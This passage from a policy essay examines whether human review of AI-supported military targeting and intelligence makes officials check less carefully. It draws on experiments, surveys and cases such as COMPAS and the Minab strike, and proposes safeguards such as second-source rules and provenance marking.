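The result about expertise may matter more in practice. Whyte takes the experts' better judgment as a sign that training can overcome bias. An expert might know that attackers often route their traffic through other countries, and so discount software that blames whichever country the traffic came from. If she stops applying that knowledge once she thinks a human analyst is involved, more training will help least under human oversight, which is the arrangement governments promise.

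Whyte's finding is stronger evidence if he assigned participants at random to scenarios with and without a person in control, because the difference in their willingness to act would then probably be an effect of the scenario. If he instead asked them afterwards how much human agency they had perceived, people already inclined to trust the information may also have been more inclined to imagine a person behind it. His abstract does not specify which method he used, and it gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

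#### Less than what?

Another article by Whyte, *Bolts from the blue*, reports two large simulations of a crisis with military and policy professionals. According to the VCU Wilder School, the school of government where he teaches, participants had no AI, had AI as a decision-support tool, or faced an AI with authority to make decisions by itself. When the AI was in charge, they hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. When it was only an aid, they behaved much as people do in a traditional crisis.

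This experiment measured requests for information, which is closer to the question than a general willingness to act. Its result also fits the idea that human control makes people ask for less, but only in comparison with an AI in charge. If, hypothetically, officials asked for four extra reports with no AI, four with AI as an aid and seven with AI in charge, they would be asking for less under human control than under AI control. But human control would not have changed their ordinary habits, because the difference would come from their being unusually careful when an AI is in charge.

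On the second reading, a belief in human control does no harm as long as officials' usual scrutiny is enough for material that a machine helped to produce. It was not enough for the report about the Chinese ship, so an official who scrutinises AI-supported intelligence as much as any other kind may be scrutinising it too little.

Participants may also have wanted different information when the AI was in charge. Whyte attributes their behaviour to uncertainty about what the technology could do, who was in command and who was morally responsible. An official who asks whether anybody can switch the system off is seeking more information, but the answer will not help her find out who attacked the power company. If most of the extra requests were like this, participants could have asked for more intelligence without corroborating the evidence any better.

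#### Caution and recklessness

Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, reports a simulation with similar conditions. National security decision-makers became wary of overstepping and reluctant to be assertive when they saw AI tools shaping key developments in a crisis. They did not react this way when AI was absent or gave human analysts only limited help. Their level of training influenced these effects.

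The study measured assertiveness, so a participant who held back may have been looking for more evidence or simply waiting. It is also unclear whose AI the participants were worried about. A VCU Wilder School release refers to an "AI-based threat", which suggests that the AI may have belonged to the attacker. People who become cautious because an enemy is using AI are not responding to the level of human control over their own systems.

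Whyte's abstract describes the sample as decision-makers from across the United States, while the release describes it as almost 700 American and European professionals. The published result may cover only the Americans, in which case it would be based on fewer people.

Most participants thought AI could strengthen human abilities, but a small group believed it could eventually replace their profession. In that group the restraint disappeared, and education did less to steer people towards prudent choices. According to the release, they accepted risks and rashly went ahead. Whyte did not assign anyone this belief, so other differences between the groups could explain the behaviour. Still, these people apparently became less careful because of their faith in machines, and needed no assurance that a person was in control. Dropping the phrase "human in the loop" from official statements would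 probably do little to make them more careful.

Hesitation can also be the worse response. According to the release, national security organisations design their training to reduce hesitancy under uncertainty. If an official waits for a fifth report while malicious software spreads from one power company to the next, the delay may do more harm than a mistaken early response would have. A simulation has to record whether decisions were right, and what harm the delay did, before anyone can call more requests for information an improvement.

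Of these three articles, only *Learning to trust Skynet* explicitly links believing that a human is in control to acting on less information. The other two show that professionals behave differently when AI takes charge. All three are by the same researcher, and the conditions in *Bolts from the blue* and the "Great Machine" article are so similar that some participants may be the same people. The three articles therefore support one another less strongly than articles by separate teams would.

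### Officers' trust in supervised systems

Paul Lushenko, a lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, has tested what makes officers trust military AI. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, part of the pool from which the United States will choose its generals and admirals. Nearly 100 gave usable answers, according to his article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Each officer read nine scenarios in which American forces used a new AI technology in a war against a near-peer adversary, and rated their trust in working with the technology from 1 to 5.

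In this conjoint experiment, the scenarios randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its precision, its degree of autonomy, the expected casualties and the kind of oversight. To find the effect of supervision, Lushenko could compare the average rating of supervised systems with that of autonomous ones. Because precision varied at random in both groups, differences in precision should roughly cancel out. The survey produced more than 800 ratings, but each officer gave up to nine, so they are less informative than ratings from 800 separate people would be. Lushenko also acknowledges that the officers are not representative of the armed forces.

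Officers trusted a system more when humans supervised it, when its use was nonlethal and when it rarely misidentified targets. Trust fell sharply for autonomous systems in lethal operations. Trust also rose when the system's use complied with international law, even when the officers read that adversaries such as China or Russia were adopting the technology too.

In a written comment, one officer came close to stating a lower evidence threshold for systems with a human in control. The officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", so presumably a system with an accountable human could be less accurate. The comment is about which systems to field, however, and an officer who holds this view might still examine every individual target. The officer's reason is accountability, and an armed force that reasoned this way would be accepting more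 errors in return for knowing whom to blame. Having someone to punish after a bad strike does not make the target any more likely to be correct, unless the prospect of punishment makes that person check more carefully.

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission's success. This too resembles a lower standard of evidence, but the cadets seem to have accepted it for the sake of the mission, so the result does not show that supervision made them more tolerant of errors.

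Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports that some human control also increased trust in AI that helps leaders deliberate about strategy. He ran that survey in the same month at the same two colleges, so it probably included many of the same officers and adds little independent confirmation.

He defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one perceives that it will reliably perform as expected, and he accepts that such trust may amount to over-reliance. He also cites research on trust by proxy, in which people come to trust AI by watching others work with it. A general whose analysts use a targeting program every day could easily come to trust it this way, even if they use it because she told them to.

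Lushenko regards his results as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The officers did weigh precision, casualties and law, but the scenarios gave them that information without their having to ask for it. An officer who lowers her rating when she reads that a system often misidentifies targets might never have asked about misidentification if the scenario had left it out. To learn whether supervision makes officers less curious, researchers would have to withhold the precision figure and count how many officers asked for it.

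### Public support in nine countries

Surveys of the public provide less direct evidence on this question, because respondents neither use the systems nor act on their output. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) draws on a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people across China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

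The survey covered three lethal and three nonlethal uses of military AI. In each group, the AI could support a decision, act with a human in the loop or act autonomously. Public support was consistently higher for nonlethal uses and fell as automation increased. In every country, people supported fully autonomous lethal force least. Support differed relatively little among most of the other uses, so the public's unease is concentrated on machines that kill without a human decision.

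A government could conclude from this that promising a human in the loop will make lethal AI more acceptable, but not that the public would then stop asking questions. Some respondents may prefer human control because they want more scrutiny, with somebody examining the evidence before a strike.

Support for military AI is a poor guide to trust in it. Jungherr and colleagues predicted that people who saw AI as risky would support its military uses less, but these people supported them more. The researchers suggest that some respondents may see military AI as a strategic necessity. A person can fear a technology and still want her country to have it, perhaps because she fears a rival having it more. Perceived benefits of AI predicted support most strongly, followed by hawkish views on the use of force. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy mattered mainly for support of fully autonomous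 lethal force.

Trust, support and scrutiny can vary independently. An officer could rate her trust in a supervised program 4 out of 5 and in an autonomous one 2 out of 5, yet open every file from both. She could also distrust the autonomous program but support buying it because an enemy has one, then approve its output unread because her commander wants an answer within the hour. Measuring how closely she checked would require a record of what she opened, asked for and did, because her trust rating and her vote on the purchase would show only her expectations and preferences.

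### When asking for less is reasonable

People who believe that a human supervises a system may infer that its output is better, and they may be right. Suppose software produces 100 reports, of which 20 are wrong. If a reviewer removes 15 of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones, 85 reports remain, of which 5, or about 6 percent, are wrong. A minister who knows this has good reason to check the reviewed reports less than she would the software's raw output.

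If 20 of 100 reports are wrong and a reviewer removes only one of the wrong ones, the minister receives 99 reports, 19 of them wrong. The error rate has fallen only from 20 to 19 percent, so she should check these reports almost as closely as unreviewed ones. An aide could truthfully tell her that a human had reviewed every report, whether the reviewer was this one or the better one. She would be right to believe it, but she could safely check much less only if the better reviewer had done the work. Her trust is misplaced to the extent that she reduces her checking by more than the review has reduced the errors.

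Lushenko's survey partly addresses this explanation. Officers saw how precise each system was and still trusted supervised systems more, so they were not simply assuming that supervised software identifies targets better. They could still have assumed that the supervisor would catch some of the remaining mistakes, which may be sensible or naive depending on the supervisor. Some may also have wanted a human to decide whether to kill, even if they didn't expect fewer errors.

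Decision-makers may also ask for less information for reasons unrelated to who is in control. One reason is that AI can make people confident in an assessment whose sources they cannot see, as Jacquelyn Schneider told Keating. A minister might ask few questions about a polished report because it has no visible gaps, whether she thinks a person or a program wrote it. In the experiment with Israeli personnel, participants approved strikes more readily on information from human officers than from software, which suggests that the apparent source matters too. However, the experiment did not compare levels of human control over the same software.

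### An experiment that would separate justified from misplaced trust

The participants should be people who act on intelligence, such as staff officers and civilian officials. They would judge a series of reports, each claiming that a building is a military site. The researchers would know what every building really was and would make some of the claims false. After reading a report, participants could order a strike, reject the target or request more material, such as the original imagery, a second source or a call with an analyst. Each request would use up some of their limited time, because participants might otherwise ask for everything.

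Some participants would learn that software had sent the reports automatically, and others that an officer had approved each one. A third group would be told that human analysts had produced the same reports without AI. This group is needed to tell whether human control had made people less careful than usual or an AI in charge had made them more careful. *Bolts from the blue* used a condition without AI as a similar baseline. The wording and layout would be identical for all groups, so that differences in presentation could not explain the result.

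Participants would also receive different information about the officer's record. The error rates below continue the example of 100 reports with 20 errors, and the reports in the experiment would have to match these rates.

| What participants know about the review | Wrong reports among those they receive | Reasonable response | Sign of misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No officer reviews the reports | 20 of 100 | Check closely | Accepting reports without checking |
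| The officer catches 1 error in 20 | 19 of 99 | Check almost as closely | Checking much less |
| The officer catches 15 errors in 20 | 5 of 85 | Check less | Hardly checking at all |
| An officer approves the reports, record unknown | Could be either of the above | Ask about the officer's record | Checking much less without asking |

The last row is closest to how officials usually hear about human control. If participants in that row checked less, the result would be hard to judge without the other rows, because they might have assumed that the officer was good at the job. If participants who knew that the officer caught 1 error in 20 reduced their checking as much as those who knew that the officer caught 15 in 20, they would be responding to the officer's presence regardless of performance.

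A further comparison would remove the reason to infer that approved reports are more accurate. The researchers could tell two groups that 19 percent of the reports they receive are wrong, and tell one of the groups that an officer has already approved the reports. Since 19 percent is the error rate after any review, both groups should need to check the reports equally carefully. If the group with approved reports still made fewer requests, they might be passing on responsibility for the decision, or they might not believe the stated figure. The researchers could test for disbelief by asking participants to estimate the error rate.

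The researchers would need to record each of the four kinds of "less information" separately. They could count the sources that participants opened and the questions they asked, note whether a second source was independent of the original report, and ask how sure participants were when they ordered a strike. They would also have to count mistakes, both strikes on civilian buildings and wrongful refusals to strike military sites. If one group asked for less information but made no more mistakes than the other, it would simply have saved time.

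Mistakes are harder to measure than requests for information. Suppose 20 percent of people in one group and 25 percent in another order a strike on a falsely identified building. If each person judges one such building, an experiment would need about 1,100 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With 700 people in three equal groups, the smallest gap it could detect as reliably is about 11 percentage points. Having each participant judge many buildings would reduce the number of people needed, but the share of false reports would have to stay realistic, because participants who keep finding errors would soon learn to check everything.

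## How can a weak human check be worse than none?

A human reviewer who catches few errors makes decisions worse if the people after her check so much less carefully that more errors get through overall. Experiments on belief in human control have not settled how much decision-makers relax their scrutiny, but simple arithmetic shows how much they would have to relax it for the reviewer to do harm.

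### An illustration in numbers

In a hypothetical example, an AI system writes 1,000 intelligence reports, of which 100 are wrong. A decision-maker who knows that nobody has reviewed them catches half of the errors, so 50 wrong reports get through. Her ministry then adds a reviewer who catches one error in ten. If the decision-maker keeps checking as before, she catches half of the 90 errors that the reviewer missed, and 45 get through. But if she stops checking because a person has already approved the reports, all 90 get through. A reviewer who caught 80 percent of the errors would let only 20 through, even if the decision-maker checked nothing.

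In general, let r be the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Let d be the share that the decision-maker catches when there is no reviewer, and e the share she catches when there is one. The reviewer does harm when

(1 − r)(1 − e) > 1 − d.

A weak reviewer can do harm even if the decision-maker still does some checking. In the example, harm begins once the decision-maker's own catch rate falls from 50 percent to below about 44 percent. A reviewer who catches at least as many errors as the decision-maker would have caught alone cannot do harm in this way, however careless the decision-maker becomes.

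The condition counts only errors that get through. A reviewer may also reject correct reports or delay urgent ones, and those harms would have to be added separately.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the decision-maker is as likely to catch an error the reviewer missed as any other error. That assumption fails if both work from the same file. Suppose the file contains clues to only 50 of the 100 errors, and the decision-maker would find all 50 by herself. If the weak reviewer finds 10 of those 50, the decision-maker can find only the other 40, however careful she is. Fifty errors still get through, as many as with no reviewer, so if she becomes any less careful, the review does harm. A better reviewer could not reach 80 percent either, because the file contains no clues to the remaining 50 errors.

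Military reviewers may often be in this position. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, describes operators who must judge a system's output under extreme time pressure "with no more information than the system itself possesses". Such an operator's approval gives a commander no new data.

### How one check weakens another

Two people can each skip a check because each assumes the other has done it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes two pilots who were supposed to independently confirm the identity of some helicopters. The second pilot could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed the other had identified them correctly.

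A related effect is social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task when they share it. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. An automated system made 144 diagnoses, and participants could verify each one by opening the raw data. People who believed that they alone were responsible fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, compared with 85 for people who believed that a partner was checking the same ones. Counting a diagnosis if either partner had checked it, the pairs covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. Two people as diligent as the solo workers, checking independently, would have covered about 137, so loafing removed roughly half of the expected gain. The sample was too small to show whether the remaining gain was real.

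The automation in that experiment never failed, so there were no errors to miss. Automation did fail in the two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), where people who shared the monitoring found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the pairs again did no better than one person. Loafing reduced the benefit of a second person in the first study and apparently removed it in the second, but neither result shows that adding a person did harm.

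#### Approval that looks like new evidence

Even a diligent decision-maker can go wrong by treating an approval as independent confirmation. Suppose an AI report identifies a building as a weapons store, and such reports are wrong 10 percent of the time. If an unconnected source with the same error rate gave the same answer, the chance that the report was wrong would fall to about 1.2 percent. The weak reviewer passes all correct reports and nine in ten wrong ones, so their approval lowers the chance only to 9.1 percent. A decision-maker who counts that approval as a second source therefore underestimates the risk more than sevenfold.

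She may not have lowered her evidence threshold. If she requires 95 percent certainty before ordering a strike, she will believe that this report meets her standard, when the true figure is about 91 percent. Telling her what the reviewer had looked at would help more than asking her to be more cautious.

#### A familiar format

A standard report format can mislead readers in the same way, because they may keep trusting it after the work behind it has changed. It misled readers in 2026, when American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship.

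In another invented example, analysts write 1,000 reports a year and 20 are wrong. The next year, a chatbot writes 200 of the 1,000, and 10 percent of its reports are wrong, while the analysts are as accurate as before. The number of wrong reports rises from 20 to 36, but the reports look the same. If readers knew which 200 came from the chatbot, they could concentrate on those, which contain more than half of the errors. Because they do not know, they have to spread their checking over all 1,000, and they have no reason to check more than they did the year before.

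### Do two-person crews reduce automation bias?

The psychologist Linda Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center, tested whether a second crew member would catch errors that a lone operator missed. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 144 students, 96 working in pairs and 48 working alone. They flew a simple simulated aircraft with a computer aid that announced events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid failed to announce six such events and gave six wrong instructions. Students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right.

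In the two-person crews, the pilot pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while doing two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Across all crews, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crew size made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error.

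Two crew members who were each as unreliable as that average but noticed problems independently would together have missed only about 0.6 events and followed about 1.8 wrong instructions. The experiment would probably have detected improvements that large. But scores varied so much that it could reliably detect only differences of about one error in six or more, so it may have missed a smaller benefit. The result is evidence against the full benefit that engineers would expect from two independent parts, but it does not show that the second person was useless or suggest that she did harm.

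The cause is also uncertain because, as Cymek and colleagues point out, Skitka's team did not measure how often each person checked the instruments. The pairs may have loafed, or the co-pilots may have been busy with their multiplication. A co-pilot who noticed a problem also had to alert the pilot before the pilot responded.

In a parallel study at NASA Ames, professional pilots flying in pairs also showed automation bias. As Skitka acknowledges, the study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it cannot show whether one pilot would have done better or worse.

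### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make the facilities less secure. Each additional guard might be working with the terrorists, and guards might shirk because they expected their colleagues to act. An organisation that felt well protected might also take greater risks, which is known as overcompensation.

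Engineers often add spare parts to a machine on the assumption that one part's failure will not affect the others. Sagan argued that people do not behave like spare parts, because they know about one another. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed but showed that the size of the effect depends heavily on how shirking works. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn proposed multiplying it by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. The table shows the results if one successful guard is enough to stop an attack and the guards succeed or fail independently.

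| Number of guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a force of six guards provides no protection. Bunn found gradual decline more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not expect each guard to become useless. He also noted that nobody had published data on how much guards shirk. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation in *How a System Backfires* supported two of Sagan's three explanations. A simulation can show that a mechanism would produce the effect under given assumptions, but showing that those assumptions are right would require evidence from real guards.

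Even on Sagan's assumption, a second guard helps, and the force does worse than a single guard only when it reaches five. In the illustration with AI reports, one extra person was enough to do harm. Sagan's guards are all equally capable, but the reviewer was much worse than the decision-maker who stopped checking because of her. A poor reviewer who reassures a good decision-maker can therefore do far more harm than a competent analyst added to a team that doesn't need one.

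### Permission to use a riskier system

The calculation so far depends on the ministry using the AI in the same way with or without a reviewer. But a promise of human review may persuade officials to adopt a system they would otherwise reject, or to use it more widely. With no reviewer, 50 errors get through in 1,000 reports. A good reviewer reduces that to 20, even if the decision-maker stops checking. If the ministry is so reassured that it uses the AI for 3,000 reports, 60 errors get through, more than before it had a reviewer. The extra reports may be worth having, but the ministry can no longer claim that the reviewer has reduced the total number of errors.

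*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, argues more broadly that these policies give officials and the public a false sense of security about flawed algorithms, because people generally cannot provide the protection the policies promise. Green examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and material on algorithms used in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven demanded "meaningful" human involvement. He based his conclusion that people cannot generally provide this protection on earlier research.

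His most detailed example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Wisconsin's Supreme Court was concerned about errors and bias in such software and about defendants' right to due process, but it allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores when sentencing if they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

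Green finds this reasoning contradictory. If a score may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway, there is no reason to use it. To improve sentencing, scores must change some sentences, and the judge then has to know when a score is wrong. Green cites research showing that judges often override such scores to detain people the algorithm recommended for release, and treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In his view, the court had little evidence that human oversight made COMPAS acceptable, though it would not have accepted COMPAS without that oversight.

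The court made discretion a condition of using the tool, so the case is good evidence that a promise of human judgment can affect whether an institution permits a tool. It does not show how often this happens, or whether agencies would have rejected the algorithms without the promise of a human safeguard. Green's cases are also civilian, and nobody has reported whether Israeli commanders would have accepted Lavender's reported error rate of about 10 percent if officers did not have to approve each name.

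An ineffective reviewer can also protect a bad system by taking the blame for it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies mainly responsible because they chose to use the system. If leaders can discipline an operator after each error, they have less reason to improve or withdraw the software.

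### When a second check helps

Redundancy often works, and in theory the gains are large. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of an inspector who finds 70 percent of faulty parts. Two such inspectors working independently would find 91 percent, and three would find 97.3 percent.

Cymek also tested how independently real pairs work. Participants searched images for rare targets, as radiologists search mammograms, either alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair. In one experiment, the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks. Neither inspector reduced their effort, and the pairs found more targets than people working alone, though they also raised more false alarms. In the other experiment, second inspectors saw the first inspector's marks and spent significantly less time searching,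 but the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

If the first check is strong, a second check can become much weaker and still leave people better off. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had apparently already inspected. The robot's marks covered all but five of 96 defects. Students who saw the marks found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone, so they appear to have paid less attention. Together, though, the robot and a student missed an average of fewer than two of the 96 defects. A student working alone would have missed about 15, assuming the same miss rate for all 96 defects as for those five.

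Skitka found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the simulated aircraft. Students with the computer aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without any aid missed only 0.18 of them. Yet the students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events overall, compared with 83.7 for the others, because the aid was usually right. A military that measured only the total would correctly conclude that the aid worked on average, but it could still have a serious problem if the few events the aid missed were the ones that killed people.

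People also seem to keep checking when they have a personal stake or can see that their colleague makes mistakes. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, participants who expected feedback on their own performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs regained their advantage. Cymek describes a study of document checking in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. Those readers could see the quality of the earlier work and adjust to it, but a minister who hears only that "a human reviewed this" cannot.

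Some two-person rules exist mainly to stop one disloyal person from acting alone, so the second person can be useful without being good at finding mistakes. Armed forces, for example, require at least two people to be present when anyone handles nuclear weapons, and Bunn notes that Russia's nuclear guard forces require three. A rule that two officers must approve a strike might prevent one of them from ordering an unauthorised attack without catching a false address that both have read in the same file.

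To catch that address, the second officer needs evidence that the first did not have. In the illustration with 1,000 reports, the weak reviewer was useless when she worked from the decision-maker's file. If she instead ordered new photographs and caught 10 errors that could not be detected from the file, the decision-maker could still catch the usual 50, and 40 errors would get through instead of 50.

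## Which changes make human review work better?

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in March 2003, the US Army tried to give its crews more control by keeping the launchers on standby, so that a person had to take a deliberate step before a missile could fire. Ten days later a tactical director ordered units to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the order automatically started an engagement, and the missile killed the US Navy pilot Nathan White. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, recounts this in a 2026 paper on autonomous weapons. The paper draws on a study by John Hawley, who found that the director either did not know about the automatic step or forgot it under pressure.

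The Army had added a human decision without making sure the human understood it. The changes that researchers, campaigners and officials now propose for AI-supported targeting could fail in similar ways. A useful change has to catch errors without taking more time than armed forces will accept, and it has to be hard to comply with formally without changing how reviews are done.

### Evidence the machine did not use

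A reviewer who has only the machine's own file cannot catch an error that the file does not reveal. A second-source rule would require her to check evidence the machine had not used. The software would list everything it had used for a nomination. She would then look for something not on the list that could have contradicted the nomination, such as a photograph taken this week, and record what it showed. If she found nothing, the commander would learn that the nomination had no independent support.

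At Minab, a closer check of the target depended on someone already being suspicious. Former officials told Semafor that reviewers normally go over targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can request that computer vision software compare satellite images for changes. But a reviewer who has not compared new images with old ones has little reason to suspect anything, and it is unclear whether anyone at Minab requested the comparison. A second-source rule would make that comparison compulsory.

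Software could do part of this with little effort. The Decoder describes a proposal to check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person. But a public map can be out of date, and an enemy could register an arms depot as a school, so a mismatch should prompt a review rather than delete the target.

Outside sources also protect against sabotage. ARI warns that an enemy could corrupt a targeting program's training data so that the program consistently mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. Neither the operator nor the program could detect the error at the time, but a photograph from a separate source might reveal it.

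The best experimental support for independent review comes from Cymek's image-search study, in which pairs of inspectors found more targets when the second could not see the first one's marks. Both inspectors looked at the same images, so the study tested the effect of judging independently but did not test whether giving each inspector separate evidence helps.

A new photograph may take hours to obtain, and no military has enough drones to look again at 1,000 buildings a day. A military could reserve its drones for targets with old evidence or many people nearby. A rule requiring a second source becomes a formality when staff count a report that repeats the old database entry.

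### Marking where a claim came from

To avoid that mistake, readers need to see which reports share an origin. Provenance marking would label each claim with its original source, the date, and what people and software had done to it. The label would stay with the claim when an analyst pasted it into another report. If someone corrected the original, everyone who had relied on it would be notified. In the case of the Chinese ship, officers could have seen from the start that a chatbot had interpreted the cargo information, which they discovered only shortly before the boarding.

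Marking AI-written reports can help reviewers a lot when those reports are less reliable than others. Suppose again that a chatbot writes 200 of 1,000 reports and makes 20 of the 36 errors. A reader who has time to check 200 reports thoroughly will find about 7 errors if she picks at random. If the chatbot's reports are marked, she can check those instead and find 20.

A label that says only "AI-assisted" would soon lose this advantage. Once software has translated a sentence or corrected the spelling in every report, all 1,000 carry the label and the reader has to find the 7 errors among them again. The label therefore has to show whether software drew the conclusion or only translated or corrected the text. The label could also make readers reject correct claims, since *Black Box Warfare* found that Israeli personnel were less willing to approve strikes based on information from software.

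Software can add marks automatically in almost no time, but connecting the databases that must carry them has been slow. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the one used for targeting, and that American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If a remark never reaches the database, as happened with one an analyst made about the Minab school in 2019, a mark can't include it.

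The Minab and Chinese ship cases illustrate what can happen when readers cannot trace a claim, but they are not evidence that an officer with a hundred reports to read would look at the marks.

### What changed in Maven after Minab

After Minab, the United States responded largely by having software check people's work. A person familiar with the changes told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir had given Maven new functions that "re-review underlying intelligence". These functions look for facts that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

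The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, reports that Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes. Maven now helps analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use, and planners draw on more open-source information about civilian activity near a target. Centcom also tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing targets before a strike.

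These changes address the kind of outdated record that led to the school strike. But Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school, the entry stays wrong until a person changes it, and the school could return on the next target list. Pentagon officials also say that Maven does not remove targets by itself, so someone has to act on each flag.

The only public evidence that the changes work is the same unnamed person's statement that the new functions have caught some anomalies. Apparently nobody has published how many anomalies they caught or missed, or how often they raised false alarms. A proper test would run Maven on sites whose real use the testers know, including clinics and schools that old records class as military. It would leave out Minab, since the engineers had that case in mind, and someone other than Palantir would choose the sites.

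The new functions could also make people less careful. Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to warn them about stale intelligence. That expectation is now partly correct, so they will find a lack of warnings more convincing. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong and staff used to catch five of them. If the re-review flags six and staff stop checking unflagged targets, four errors get through, one fewer than before. If it flags only four, six get through, one more than before.

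The extra open-source data also affects the second-source rule, because business listings and public maps are no longer independent evidence once Maven uses them. A reviewer who finds the same listing online has confirmed only that Maven copied it correctly.

### A judgment before the machine's answer

The system could make sure an analyst forms her own view by first showing her the images and reports on a building without the AI's label. She would write down what she thinks the building is and how sure she is, and the system would lock her answer before revealing the AI's. If the two answers differed, she would record what settled the matter or pass the file to a colleague. This would also preserve her skill, because she would still be assessing evidence herself.

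Experiments on military tasks give less support than one might expect to the idea that people should answer before seeing the AI's advice. In the aircraft studies, everyone answered first, so the studies did not test whether the order mattered. Volunteers in the Merced drone simulation also answered first but usually deferred to the robot. They could no longer look at the image by then, which suggests that analysts should be able to reopen the evidence after seeing the AI's answer. Cymek's second inspectors searched less when they saw earlier marks, but those marks came from a person, not a machine.

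A full independent judgment uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 targets would take 333 hours. A force could instead make these judgments for one target in ten, chosen at random, which would take about 33 hours. The other 900 targets would gain no direct protection, but a sudden rise in disagreements between reviewers and the program would be a sign that the program or its data had changed.

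An analyst in a hurry can satisfy the rule by always writing "possibly military", since that fits almost any answer the machine gives. Asking for a definite classification and a percentage would make this harder, but she would still need to be able to answer "I can't tell", an answer people in the film-trivia experiments largely stopped giving once AI advice was available.

### Uncertainty and contrary evidence

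An analyst who sees only a label such as "weapons store" can't tell that the evidence for it may be weak. A more useful screen would show, next to the label, the age of the newest evidence, the software's past accuracy in similar conditions, and the strongest evidence against the label, such as an intercepted call suggesting that the building is a bakery.

The software's accuracy record has to come from tests, because its own confidence estimate can be badly wrong. Air Force Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting program that in 2021 was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. An officer who believed that estimate would have expected 10 mistakes in every 100 identifications, when there were about 75.

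Average accuracy figures can also mislead. The same article cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Current software may do much better, but an officer looking at a cloudy image would still need to know how accurate it is in cloudy conditions.

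Explanations made Israeli personnel more thoughtful in *Black Box Warfare*, but that does not show that they caught more errors. The short rationales in Shaw and Nave's puzzles did not stop most people from following wrong answers.

Reading an extra paragraph takes seconds, but finding good contrary evidence takes longer. If the program that made the nomination also selects the evidence against it, it may overlook the same report both times. An analyst who sees a weak objection on every file will also learn to skip the objections, as the Therac-25's operators did with its error messages.

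### Training on real errors

A general warning that the robot could be wrong did not stop the Merced volunteers from deferring to it. More specific training would start from the system's past errors, sorted by cause. Analysts would review a mix of correct and incorrect files and learn after each one whether it contained an error and, if so, what should have alerted them to it.

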